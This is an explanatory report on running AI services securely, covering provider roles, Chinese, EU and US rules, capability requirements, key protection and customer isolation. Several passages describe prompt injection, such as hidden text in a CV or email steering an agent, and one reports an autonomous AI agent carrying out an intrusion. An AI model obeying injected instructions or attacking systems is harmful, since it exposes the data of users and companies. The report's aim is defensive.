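# Security operations for AI services and the capabilities a provider needs

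## What an AI service is and what its security staff do

An AI service gives customers access to a running AI model through an app or a programming interface. Customers send text, images or files to computers that the provider owns or rents, and get answers back. Examples include chat assistants, coding tools and the interfaces that other companies use to build their own products. Security operations is the daily work of keeping such a service secure after launch, which is needed because software flaws, stolen passwords and malicious customers keep turning up.

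The worked numbers from here on describe an invented provider. It handles 10 million requests a day from 50,000 accounts, or about 116 requests a second and an average of 200 a day per account. It runs its model on rented machines. It also sells an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, files, code or a browser. This provider's agent can read a customer's email and files.

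### The path of one request

Suppose a bookkeeper asks that agent to find a supplier's latest invoice in her mailbox and draft a reply. Her request and the standing instructions from the app's developer make up the prompt. The app sends the prompt with an access key, a string of characters that lets a program use the service and identifies the account to bill. The provider's software uses the key to find the account, then checks that the account is active, has permission to use the agent and is within its limits. These checks establish that the sender has the key, but not who the sender is.

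An access key is one kind of secret, which is any password, key or other credential that gives access to a system. Engineers often call credentials "tokens" too, which can be confusing because a text token is a small piece of text, the unit in which providers count and bill model use.

After the key check, the request goes through filters. A classifier, which is a smaller model or a set of rules, scores the request as harmful or harmless. Depending on the score, the service passes the request on, blocks it, or marks it for a person to review.

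The model then runs. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider. The model produces output one text token at a time, and in the bookkeeper's case the first output is a structured instruction to search her mail for the supplier's name. Ordinary software carries out the search with the permissions she has granted, adds the emails it finds to the prompt, and runs the model again. This loop may repeat several times before the model produces a draft, so one customer request can require a dozen runs. Another classifier may score the draft before she sees it.

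Finally, the service logs the request. A minimal log holds the time, the account, the key and the number of text tokens. Many services also keep a trace, the stored record of a model session, including prompts, answers and tool use. The bookkeeper's trace would contain the invoice and any other mail the search returned. Some customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. This protects them if someone breaks into the provider's storage, but it also leaves security staff with much less evidence when they investigate.

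### Three kinds of provider

The bookkeeper deals with one company, but several may have handled her request. A model provider trains a model and offers it to others. An application provider builds a product on its own model or another company's. A hosting provider runs models for other companies, on its own or rented machines. A large company can be all three. The invented provider is an application provider because it sells an agent. It also runs the model itself, so it has most of a hosting provider's work.

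Industry bodies divide these roles in nearly the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes a catalogue of controls for AI, has separate guidance for each role, showing which risks each kind of company should examine first. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) focus risk assessments on training data and the robustness of the model. For companies that build products, the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) emphasize secure integration, checks on input and output, and protection of users. The Alliance's closest match to a hosting provider is an "orchestrated service provider". The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) prioritize the infrastructure that serves the model, the separation of customers on shared machines, and availability. Virtualization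 Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the company that rents out the machines as a further role in the same scheme.

These companies form chains. A note-taking app sends its users' text to a host, the host rents computers from a cloud company, and the user has probably heard only of the app. One company therefore often holds another's customer data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that intruders at the hosting provider Fireworks AI accessed chat transcripts from the workspace app Notion. Suppliers that don't handle the model can also hold data worth stealing. OpenAI had to warn users of its programming interface about phishing after an incident at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, exposed names, email addresses and account data such as user IDs.

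When several companies supply parts of an AI service and something goes wrong, each has a reason to blame another. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition for AI security, proposes that every component have exactly one accountable party. Its main example is a customer-service chatbot that gives away personal data after a prompt injection. In this kind of attack, instructions hidden in content a model reads are meant to make it act for the attacker. Under the framework, the model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to such instructions and for documenting that weakness. The platform is accountable for keeping its customers isolated from one another, and the application's developer for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding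 which data it could reach.

The "one accountable party" rule is harder to apply than it sounds. In CoSAI's own chart, customer and provider share the application layer on a managed platform, so the rule is meaningful there only after someone has divided the layer into parts and named who is accountable for each. Microsoft likewise tells its customers that their duties depend on whether they buy a finished application, a platform or bare infrastructure. CoSAI's framework leaves the consequences of failure to law and contract.

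### Two jobs

Security staff at an AI service have two jobs, and companies often give them to different teams.

One job of an AI service's security staff is to keep attackers away from the model weights, secrets, stored traces and machines. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, had an intrusion in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

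The other job is to keep customers from doing harm with the service. A customer with a real account and a valid key can make harmful requests that a firewall won't stop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who used AI in late 2025 to speed up scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Staff need classifiers, a view of each account's behaviour over time, and the authority to suspend a paying customer. They also need patience with false alarms. If the invented provider's classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

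The two jobs conflict, because a long record of what customers wrote makes misuse easier to catch but is also what an intruder would like to find. They also overlap, because a thief using a stolen access key looks like the key's owner in the log. If the two teams do not share what they see, one may treat the case as a customer breaking the rules while the other never learns that the key was stolen.

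### Ordinary security operations, and what is different here

Much of the work would be the same at any company that runs software on the internet. Staff keep a list of machines and accounts, install fixes for software flaws, control who can log in to what, collect logs, and look into alerts. When an alert turns out to be a real attack, they begin containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading before its cause has been removed.

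AI services still face ordinary threats. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. In 83% of the cloud incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's response firm, intruders first got in through identity problems such as stolen credentials or a help desk tricked into resetting a password. Software flaws were the way in for just 2%. In a separate sample of attacks on customers' systems in Google's own cloud, flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5%, up from 2.9% half a year earlier. The figures probably differ because companies tend to call in Mandiant for serious thefts, while the Google Cloud sample includes opportunists looking for machines to mine cryptocurrency on. A provider that rents its machines has to expect both kinds of attack and respond quickly. Attackers were installing miners about 48 hours after one flaw was disclosed, and Google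 Cloud advises blocking such attacks within 24 hours and fixing the software within 72.

Ordinary security practice does not prepare staff for attacks carried in the text a model reads. Web developers have long dealt with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form. They prevent it by marking the form's contents as data, so the database never executes them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that models offer no such marking. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in line between instructions and data. A job applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. David C thinks a complete cure may never come, and advises designers to limit what the surrounding system lets the model do. Any stranger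 with the bookkeeper's email address can therefore put text in front of her agent without an account at the provider.

Outputs also vary because software usually picks each text token partly at random from the likely candidates. The same prompt can give a safe answer once and a bad one the next time, so testers can't rely on a single pass, as they often do in ordinary testing. If a fault appears in one run out of a thousand, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Running the prompt again may also fail to reproduce what the model did, so without a trace of the original run, investigators may never find out what happened.

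Traces are dangerous to keep, though, because people paste passwords, contracts and source code into prompts, and coding agents pick up credentials from the files they read. Ordinary web logs seldom contain anything as useful to an attacker. *Fireworks AI Breach* (Marc David, 2026) describes stored coding-agent traces whose unredacted credentials gave an attacker the means to tamper with another piece of software.

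Attackers also steal computing time, which is easy to sell. LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's paid model access, usually with stolen access keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) explains how the trade works. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes its figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some victims before they cut off the access. Techzine reported in September 2026 that resellers in one campaign charged 40 to 60 percent below the retail price. These thieves may not want the victim's data, so an alarm that monitors only for data leaving the victim's systems will not detect the fraudulent charges.

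Finally, the adversary may be a paying customer. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a competitor can do it without permission by opening accounts and asking questions. According to Techzine, attempts to copy Google's models in this general way have sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts. The invented provider takes ten days to receive 100 million prompts from all its customers combined. Any single prompt may look harmless, and the evidence is in the pattern across many requests and accounts.

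### The cycle of work

The work starts with capability requirements. A capability requirement is something a provider must be able to do, stated so that an outsider can check it. An example is "Staff can switch off any access key within 15 minutes of judging it stolen", which an outsider can check by timing the response. A statement like "We take key security seriously" is too vague to check. Requirements come from law, contracts, standards and the provider's own past incidents. The table follows the access-key requirement through the whole cycle at the invented provider. All its figures, including the 15 minutes, are illustrative.

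| Stage | What the staff do about stolen access keys |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Set the 15-minute limit and name the person who answers for it |
| Protection | Give each customer program its own key, with a spending cap, so that switching off one key does not stop the rest |
| Logging | Record which key made each request, when, from where and for how many text tokens |
| Detection | Raise an alert when a key that normally makes 200 requests a day makes 20,000 in an hour |
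| Response | Switch off the key, look for others that the same thief is using, and find out how the key leaked |
| Reporting | Tell the customer, and any authority that the law requires, what happened and what the thief could reach |
| Testing | Use a planted key as a thief would, and time every step from the first request to the shutdown |

The order matters because each stage limits the ones after it, which teams that begin by buying detection software tend to discover late. Staff cannot set an alert on a detail that nobody logged. If ten programs share one key and it is stolen, the person on call has to choose between leaving the thief with access and cutting off all ten programs.

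If the test with the planted key runs for two hours before anyone notices, the provider has to change its alerts, its staffing or what it promises. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for an independent assessment at least once a year, further assessments after significant changes, and a follow-up check that each repair has worked. Attackers can exploit a new flaw in two days, so the provider's own staff need to run small tests like the planted key far more often than the assessors visit.

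## Turning laws and standards into capabilities a provider can be checked on

No single law covers the security of a running AI service. A provider has to assemble its requirements from statutes, voluntary standards and drafts, which were often written for a different kind of company. Which ones apply depends on the provider's role, where its customers are, and how much computing went into training its model. These requirements can differ between two products of the same company, so the provider should check each product separately.

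The roles have different names in each text. In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one. ETSI, a European standards body, divides companies into developers, system operators and data custodians, and one company can be several of these. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud. As a system operator it must secure the machines the model runs on, and as a developer it must document where the training data came from.

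Suppose the hypothetical provider runs a model whose weights another company published. It sells in the EU and the United States and is considering opening its agent to the public in China.

### China

China has the most detailed rules on daily operation. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public through an app or a programming interface. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

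GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the "/T" indicates; mandatory standards are labelled GB. The binding rules are China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, which require services with influence on public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists GB/T 45654 as the technical basis for that filing. Regulators often measure compliance with binding laws against recommended standards, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), so a company that has to file has good reason to treat GB/T 45654 as mandatory. More than 700 generative models had registered by the end of 2025, but the introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's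 English translation of the standard, questions whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and much of the standard concerns what the model may write. Its operating clauses require a provider to:

- monitor inputs continuously for injection attacks and data theft
- keep the systems that train models apart from those that serve customers
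- repeat its safety assessment after important model updates
- back up data, models and tools, and plan how to restore them
- offer a complaints channel, with a time limit for handling each complaint
- employ monitoring staff in numbers that suit the size of the service
- announce a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, is drafting more on operations. Its January 2026 draft guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), or "general guidelines for the security of AI applications", sorts applications into five risk grades and grades the security maturity of each company that builds or runs them. A company whose maturity falls below the application's grade should improve or let another company take over. In operation, the company should have an emergency plan and, for major incidents, be able to shut the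 service down quickly or switch to a backup, and to return to an earlier version. One person holds primary responsibility for security.

A draft standard from July 2026 sets out the method for grading applications. The draft on measuring a company's maturity followed on 26 August, with comments open until 25 October (USITO, *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments*, 2026). A provider can use these drafts for planning, but they are not binding.

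SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes a proposed mandatory standard for agents, with provisions on tool permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, log retention, monitoring and emergency shutdown. It would cover agents in the cloud as well as on phones and computers, so the invented provider's email agent would probably fall under it. Some stakeholders objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules this early could hold back innovation. A separate proposal on agents' data would give summaries and other derived data the same protection as the originals, so the bookkeeper's agent would have to protect a stored summary of an invoice as it does the invoice.

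### The European Union

The AI Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. The EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main changes are later deadlines for high-risk systems and some new prohibitions (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

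Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. They fall on the company that trained the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The invented provider's fine-tuning uses far less than that. The provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The Omnibus gave existing systems extra time to mark generated content, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the extension does not cover the duty to inform people.

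Most of the Act's operating duties concern high-risk systems. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must build in automatic event logs, protect the system against tampering, and monitor how it performs after sale. If the system does not comply with the rules, the provider must correct, disable or withdraw it. An email agent is not high-risk in itself, but a version sold for sorting job applications would be. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its promotional material, so a sales page that carelessly advertises a high-risk use can add to the security team's duties.

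The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing, and must protect the model's weights until they publish or delete them. A developer above the threshold that does not sign must show adequate security in another way. The invented provider runs published weights and trained nothing on that scale, so the chapter does not apply to it. The EU's general data protection law still applies, and has required "appropriate" security for personal data since 2018.

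### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, these developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

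Neither law contains much about running a service from day to day. A company that only runs other companies' models falls outside both, even if it has millions of customers and stores their email.

### Voluntary standards

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard from December 2025, comes closest to a general baseline for securing AI systems. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Many of its provisions use "shall", but they bind a company only if the company claims to conform or a contract requires it to. The standard requires system operators to keep an inventory of their AI assets, log system and user activity, search the logs for anomalies, and maintain a tested incident plan. Following it does not create a legal presumption that a company meets the AI Act, because only harmonised standards do that and ETSI did not write this one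 as a harmonised standard.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST is extending its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published an "initial preliminary draft" of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. The profile sets AI priorities within the framework's existing functions, such as protecting systems and detecting attacks. It is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI, which its *Comment & Save the Date Now!* listed for discussion at a January 2026 workshop. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53,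 to one situation, such as running a single agent. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, so it often appears in their suppliers' contracts.

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 covers information security in general, and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers the management of AI. Both are voluntary, and accredited auditors can certify a company against either. The company chooses what its certificate covers, so a buyer should read the scope printed on it. A certificate that covers only the head office gives no assurance about the machines that run the model.

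The AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue, is also voluntary and now in version 1.1. Its yearly assessments should draw on both ISO standards, so a provider can reuse much of the evidence. The assessors must be independent of the teams that build and run the system.

### The sources side by side

The EU column describes high-risk systems except where it mentions the code. In the Chinese column, "drafts" means TC260 texts that are not final.

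| Capability | GB/T 45654 and TC260 drafts | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | EN 304 223 | NIST draft profile | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Sources of training data | System documentation; code: register of weight copies | None | All AI assets | Systems, data and suppliers | Information assets and AI resources | Assets and data |
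| Access control | Separate training and serving systems; drafts: tool permissions | Protection against tampering; code: staff access | Public account of how weights are protected | Yes, including limits on interfaces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logging | Only for models on users' devices; drafts: agent logs | Automatic event logs | None | System and user actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring | Inputs, with staff to match scale | Performance after sale | None | Search of logs for anomalies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
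| Incident response | Emergency measures | Investigation and correction | Critical safety incidents | Tested response and recovery plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier control | Bought training data; drafts: partners' maturity | Written agreements | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User complaints | Channel and time limit | Complaints go to authorities | California: public can report incidents to the state | Reports of security flaws | Reports of security flaws | 42001: channel for reporting harm | No control area |
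| Suspension of service | Repeat offenders; drafts: emergency shutdown | Disabling or withdrawing a system | None | Return to a known good state | Containing an incident | No explicit control | Part of incident handling |

Incident response and access control appear in every column. The four columns on the right agree on almost every capability down to supplier control, so a provider that builds those six once can use the work for several assessments. None of the four includes much on handling customer complaints. The Chinese standard has the most practical clauses on complaints and on suspending users.

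The sources conflict over which content a service must refuse. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or plainly try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, but "all other questions shall be answered". Its list of risks starts with incitement to subvert state power. A provider that applied the Chinese filter worldwide would block political speech that is lawful in Europe, so a provider that enters China needs a separate filter and suspension rule for that market.

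The laws and standards are also in tension over record-keeping. The AI Act requires event logs, and the proposed Chinese agent standard would require log retention, while another TC260 proposal, on users' personal information, includes a privacy mode without long-term storage. A provider may be able to satisfy all of these by recording that an agent opened a mailbox but not storing the text of the mail.

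Laws and standards define even "incident" differently. A thief who runs up $50,000 in charges on a customer's access key has caused a security incident under ISO/IEC 27001, but nothing close to a critical safety incident under California law. The provider should record every event under its own broad definition and then check it against each legal definition, because the reporting deadlines also differ.

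None of these texts specifies how quickly a provider must disable a stolen access key, how much use counts as abnormal, or who pays the bill after LLMjacking. The provider has to set the time limit and the usage threshold itself, and settle who pays in its contracts.

### Writing a requirement

Most clauses rely on words like "appropriate", "regular" and "timely", which an assessor can't measure. A capability requirement should start from the clause's exact wording, including whether it uses "shall" or "should", and add four things.

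- **The action.** This should be something an outsider could watch happen. "Manage access" is too vague, but "remove a departing employee's login" will do.
- **The responsible person.** Name a job and a deputy, and check that both have the authority to act. Someone who needs the sales director's consent to suspend a customer does not have it.
- **The threshold.** Use the clause's own number if there is one. Otherwise work one out from the harm that delay would cause or from the staff available, and keep the calculation so that an assessor can dispute it.
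- **The evidence.** China's national test centre, in CNITSEC's *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026), a guide for companies that want its approval to sell AI security services, lists document review, interviews and practical demonstrations. The best documents are records that the work itself produces, such as the time stamp on a disabled key.

Then ask what record would show that the provider had failed. If nobody can think of one, the requirement is still too vague.

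The invented provider tries this on three clauses. The numbers are illustrative.

**Suspending users.** GB/T 45654 requires suspension or a similar measure when a user's illegal or unhealthy inputs in one day reach "a certain number". The provider must pick the number. At one false flag per thousand harmless requests, an innocent account sending the average 200 requests a day collects 0.2 false flags a day. If errors are independent and every account is average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of *k* or more false flags in a day:

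P(*k* or more) = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2! + … + 0.2^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

Across 50,000 accounts, a limit of three flags would suspend about 57 innocent customers a day, a limit of four about three a day, and a limit of five about one every nine days. The real numbers could be higher because errors cluster. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses all day may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. The provider therefore pauses an account automatically at five flags, and a person reviews each pause within an hour.

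**Keeping an inventory.** EN 304 223 requires a comprehensive inventory of assets, but it is hard to check that an inventory is complete by looking at it alone. For machines, the provider compares the inventory every day with the cloud company's bill, an independent list that includes machines engineers have forgotten. If an assessor picks 60 machines at random from the bill and finds them all in the inventory, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the billed machines are missing (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). For the agent's tools, the record of tool calls serves the same purpose, and any tool that appears there but not in the inventory is a gap.

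**Emergency shutdown.** TC260's draft guide calls for emergency shutdown in major incidents but gives no time limit. The guide does not bind the provider, but the provider adopts the measure because its agent can read customers' mail. The service receives 116 requests a second and sends one in ten to the agent, so the agent receives about 7,000 requests in ten minutes and 42,000 in an hour. The provider sets a ten-minute limit for shutdown. It also builds a separate switch for the email tool, since staff will hesitate to press a button that takes every customer offline.

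| Clause | Action | Responsible person | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654, suspension | Pause an account that keeps entering prohibited content, then review the pause | Head of customer misuse | Pause at five flags in a day; review within one hour | Time stamps of flags, pauses and decisions |
| EN 304 223, inventory | Compare the inventory with the machine bill and tool records | Head of infrastructure | Daily; list or remove each unlisted item within two working days | Saved comparisons and the date each gap closed |
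| TC260 draft guide, shutdown | Switch off the agent's access to email for all customers | Engineer on call, without prior approval | Ten minutes from the decision | Timed drill every quarter |

An assessor may think ten minutes is too long, and debating that is more useful than debating whether the provider's emergency measures are "appropriate".

### Should small providers carry the same duties?

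Lawmakers have mostly given smaller companies lighter duties. California and New York apply their main duties only to developers with large revenues. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's Omnibus eased requirements for certain categories of business. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes simpler obligations for smaller organisations.

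The main argument for this is that many security costs do not shrink with the company. Keeping one person watching alerts around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before holidays or sickness. That is a minor expense for a large provider, but it would take most of the staff of a company with eight employees. Paperwork also burdens small companies more. Agencies quote RMB 15,000 to 80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a single generative AI filing, according to China Briefing. If only large companies can afford to comply, the rules also protect them from competition.

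Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus relief is more cosmetic than real, so Brussels has mainly gained time for itself. This criticism has some force for small companies, because a later deadline does not make event logs cheaper to build.

The case for giving small and large providers the same duties is that harm depends on what a provider holds and what its systems can do. A five-person company can sell an agent that reads ten thousand mailboxes. Customers further along the supply chain may never have heard of the company, as may be true of Notion's users and Fireworks AI. Attackers also have good reason to look for the supplier with the weakest defences. TC260's draft guide takes this approach. It bases the expected maturity on the application's risk grade and does not lower it for small companies.

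Some duties, such as the one in the Chinese clause on monitoring staff, adjust to a provider's size without an exemption. If a person took a minute to review each of the invented provider's 10,000 daily false alarms, the provider would need about 28 reviewers on duty every day, each reviewing for six hours. A service with a thousandth of the traffic would need ten minutes of one person's time a day.

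Small companies have a stronger case for relief from documentation, filings and certificates than from duties where a failure would expose other people's data. Revenue is a poor guide to who should have those data-protection duties, and so is training compute, which leaves out every company that runs someone else's model. A five-person company whose agent reads email should therefore have the same ten-minute switch as the invented provider, though it could reasonably pay another firm to watch the alerts at night.

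## Protecting access keys, suppliers' access and model weights

Protection starts with a list of what needs protecting, because staff cannot guard a key or a copy of a model they don't know exists. The invented provider already checks its list of machines against the cloud company's bill and its list of the agent's tools against the record of tool calls. Its lists of anything else an attacker might want need a similar outside check.

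| Item | What to record | Independent list to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Version, origin and every place that holds a copy of the weights | A search of all storage for very large files |
| Datasets | Source, any personal data, who may read them | The storage bill |
| Keys and other secrets | Owner, what each one opens, expiry date | Exports from every system that issues keys |
| Suppliers | What they hold, what they can reach, whom to call at night | The payments ledger and staff sign-on records |
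| Software packages | Version, and which programs include it | An automated scan of running machines |
| Agents' tools | Owner and permissions | The record of tool calls |

The payments ledger omits free services, so sign-on records are also used to find them. Lisa Thiergart noted in the talk *Security* that laboratories sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. A forgotten copy can expose the weights even if the official copy is well protected.

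### Access keys and other secrets

A first inventory of keys usually turns up some that nobody uses, and deleting those takes almost no effort. The provider can also avoid storing its customers' keys by keeping only a hash of each one. Software can compute the hash from the key, but cannot feasibly recover the key from the hash if the key is long and random. When a request arrives, the software hashes the key and looks for a match, so a thief who copies the database gets no working keys. The drawback is that customers who lose a key have to create a new one.

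**Short-lived keys** limit how long a thief can use them. The provider's own programs can fetch a new key every hour from an issuing service. A key stolen at a random moment then works for another half hour on average, compared with 45 days if staff replace keys every 90 days. This doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program's machine, because the intruder can request the next key as well. The issuing service also becomes a new point of failure. If it is down for more than an hour, every program that depends on it stops.

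**Narrow permissions** limit what a stolen key can reach. The billing program needs to count text tokens, so its key should open only the usage records. Engineers can record which permissions a key uses for a month and remove the others, but this can break jobs that run only at year's end. The main burden is engineers' time, and the work recurs with every new feature. Under deadline pressure people grant broad access "for now", so each broad grant needs an expiry date.

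**Network restrictions** make a key work only from listed internet addresses. They stop a thief who finds the key in a public code repository from using it at home, but they don't stop an intruder inside the customer's network. They suit companies whose servers have fixed addresses and are inconvenient for those whose programs run on laptops or on cloud machines that change address daily. The provider should offer these restrictions to every customer and require them for keys with high spending caps.

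**Scanning for leaked secrets** finds keys in code, documents, machine images and stored traces. Scanners work much better if the provider gives its keys a recognisable prefix and a built-in checksum. With a 32-bit checksum, a random string that otherwise looks like a key has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, so staff can have matching keys disabled automatically with few mistakes. Suppliers' keys that lack these features produce more false alarms. The owner of a leaked key has to disable it, because deleting it from a code repository leaves it in the repository's history, and someone may already have copied it.

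**Rotation** means replacing a key on a schedule, even when nobody suspects a theft, so that any copies the scanners missed stop working. Staff issue the new key, move each program over to it, monitor the old key until nothing uses it, and then disable it. If all 50,000 of the invented provider's accounts replace one key every 90 days, that makes about 550 changes a day. If one in a hundred goes wrong, the support desk gets five or six calls a day. Rotation also gives staff practice. A team that has never replaced a key often doesn't know what will break without it, and will hesitate when it has 15 minutes to disable a stolen one.

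Staff logins deserve at least as much care as the keys that programs use, because many of the intrusions Mandiant handled began with identity problems. A hardware security key, a small device that staff touch to log in, defeats most phishing because it won't work on a fake site. It costs tens of dollars per person. The help desk then becomes the weak spot, since an attacker can call and claim to have lost the device, so it needs a way to verify callers' identities.

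### Keeping customers apart on shared processors

AI models run on accelerators, specialised processors that are too expensive to leave idle, so customers share them. ETSI's specification TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), sets out rules for sharing accelerators safely. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a security baseline for the platforms on which models train and run.

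Some of the rules are requirements. When the platform gives part of an accelerator to one customer, no other customer may use that part, and nobody may exceed a set quota. If customers reach accelerators over a network, the platform must be able to separate their traffic. It must also prevent customers from reading each other's content. Other rules are recommendations, marked "should". They include letting each customer manage their own encryption keys, making it hard for customers to tell who else is on the platform, and dividing accelerators in hardware so that customers don't take turns on the same circuits.

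Hardware division works well for a customer who rents part of an accelerator to run a private model, but poorly for a service in which thousands of customers use the same model. If each request at the invented provider occupies a slice of an accelerator for five seconds, an average account's 200 daily requests take about 17 minutes, and a slice reserved for that account would be idle 99% of the time. The provider instead groups requests from different accounts and runs them together. Software then has to return each answer to the right account, and a programming mistake can send one customer's text to another.

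A less obvious leak comes from reusing stored calculations. Many services store the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. If all customers share that store, a customer who gets an unusually fast answer can infer that someone else recently sent the same opening. Providers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate store, but they then have to repeat some calculations. They can avoid most of this repetition by letting all users of one app share stored results only for the developer's standing instructions.

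The provider can test the separation between accounts by planting a unique phrase in one test account and trying to retrieve it from another. It should repeat the test after every change to the software that groups requests. ETSI requires disabled debugging ports, a ban on remote logins with full administrator rights, and a start-up process that verifies the machine's software. The provider rents its machines and can't check these lower layers itself, so the cloud company has to supply the evidence.

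### Keeping research away from the live service

Researchers install new packages every day, run unfinished code and want to look at data. This is normal in research but alarming on a machine that handles customers' email. China's GB/T 45654 already requires providers to keep training and serving systems separate.

A simple method is to treat the research team as one more customer, with its own account at the cloud company, its own keys and no network route to the live service. Models move only from research to the live service, through a release step in which a second person approves the new version and software signs it. The live machines check the signature before they load the weights. TS 104 033 recommends making this check before a model answers requests. Customers' traces go to the research team only if someone approves a specific sample for a specific purpose.

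Researchers rarely need to copy model weights to work with them. In October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a list of planned security controls that included research tools with no direct access to the weights. With such tools, a researcher can run experiments through an interface that returns the results but not the weights file.

Separating research systems from the live service costs money and slows work. The provider has to wipe and rebuild idle research machines before the live service can use them at busy hours. An engineer investigating a fault that appears only with real traffic has to request a sample of that traffic and wait. If approval takes a week, people will find a way around it, so the provider should set a deadline for answering requests.

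### Suppliers, software packages and gateways

A supplier can put a provider at risk if its staff can log in to the provider's systems, if it holds the provider's data or keys, or if its software runs on the provider's machines.

Each person at the supplier should have a named account that the provider turns on only for a particular job and turns off the same day. Shared "vendor" accounts make it impossible to tell afterwards who did what. The simplest way to protect data is to send less of it. An analytics company can count visits using a random number in place of the visitor's email address, the kind of detail that Mixpanel's incident exposed. The provider should also give every supplier a separate key and write down how to disable it. A key can reach a supplier without anyone deciding to share it, as when credentials in Fireworks AI's stored traces gave an attacker a way to tamper with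 other software.

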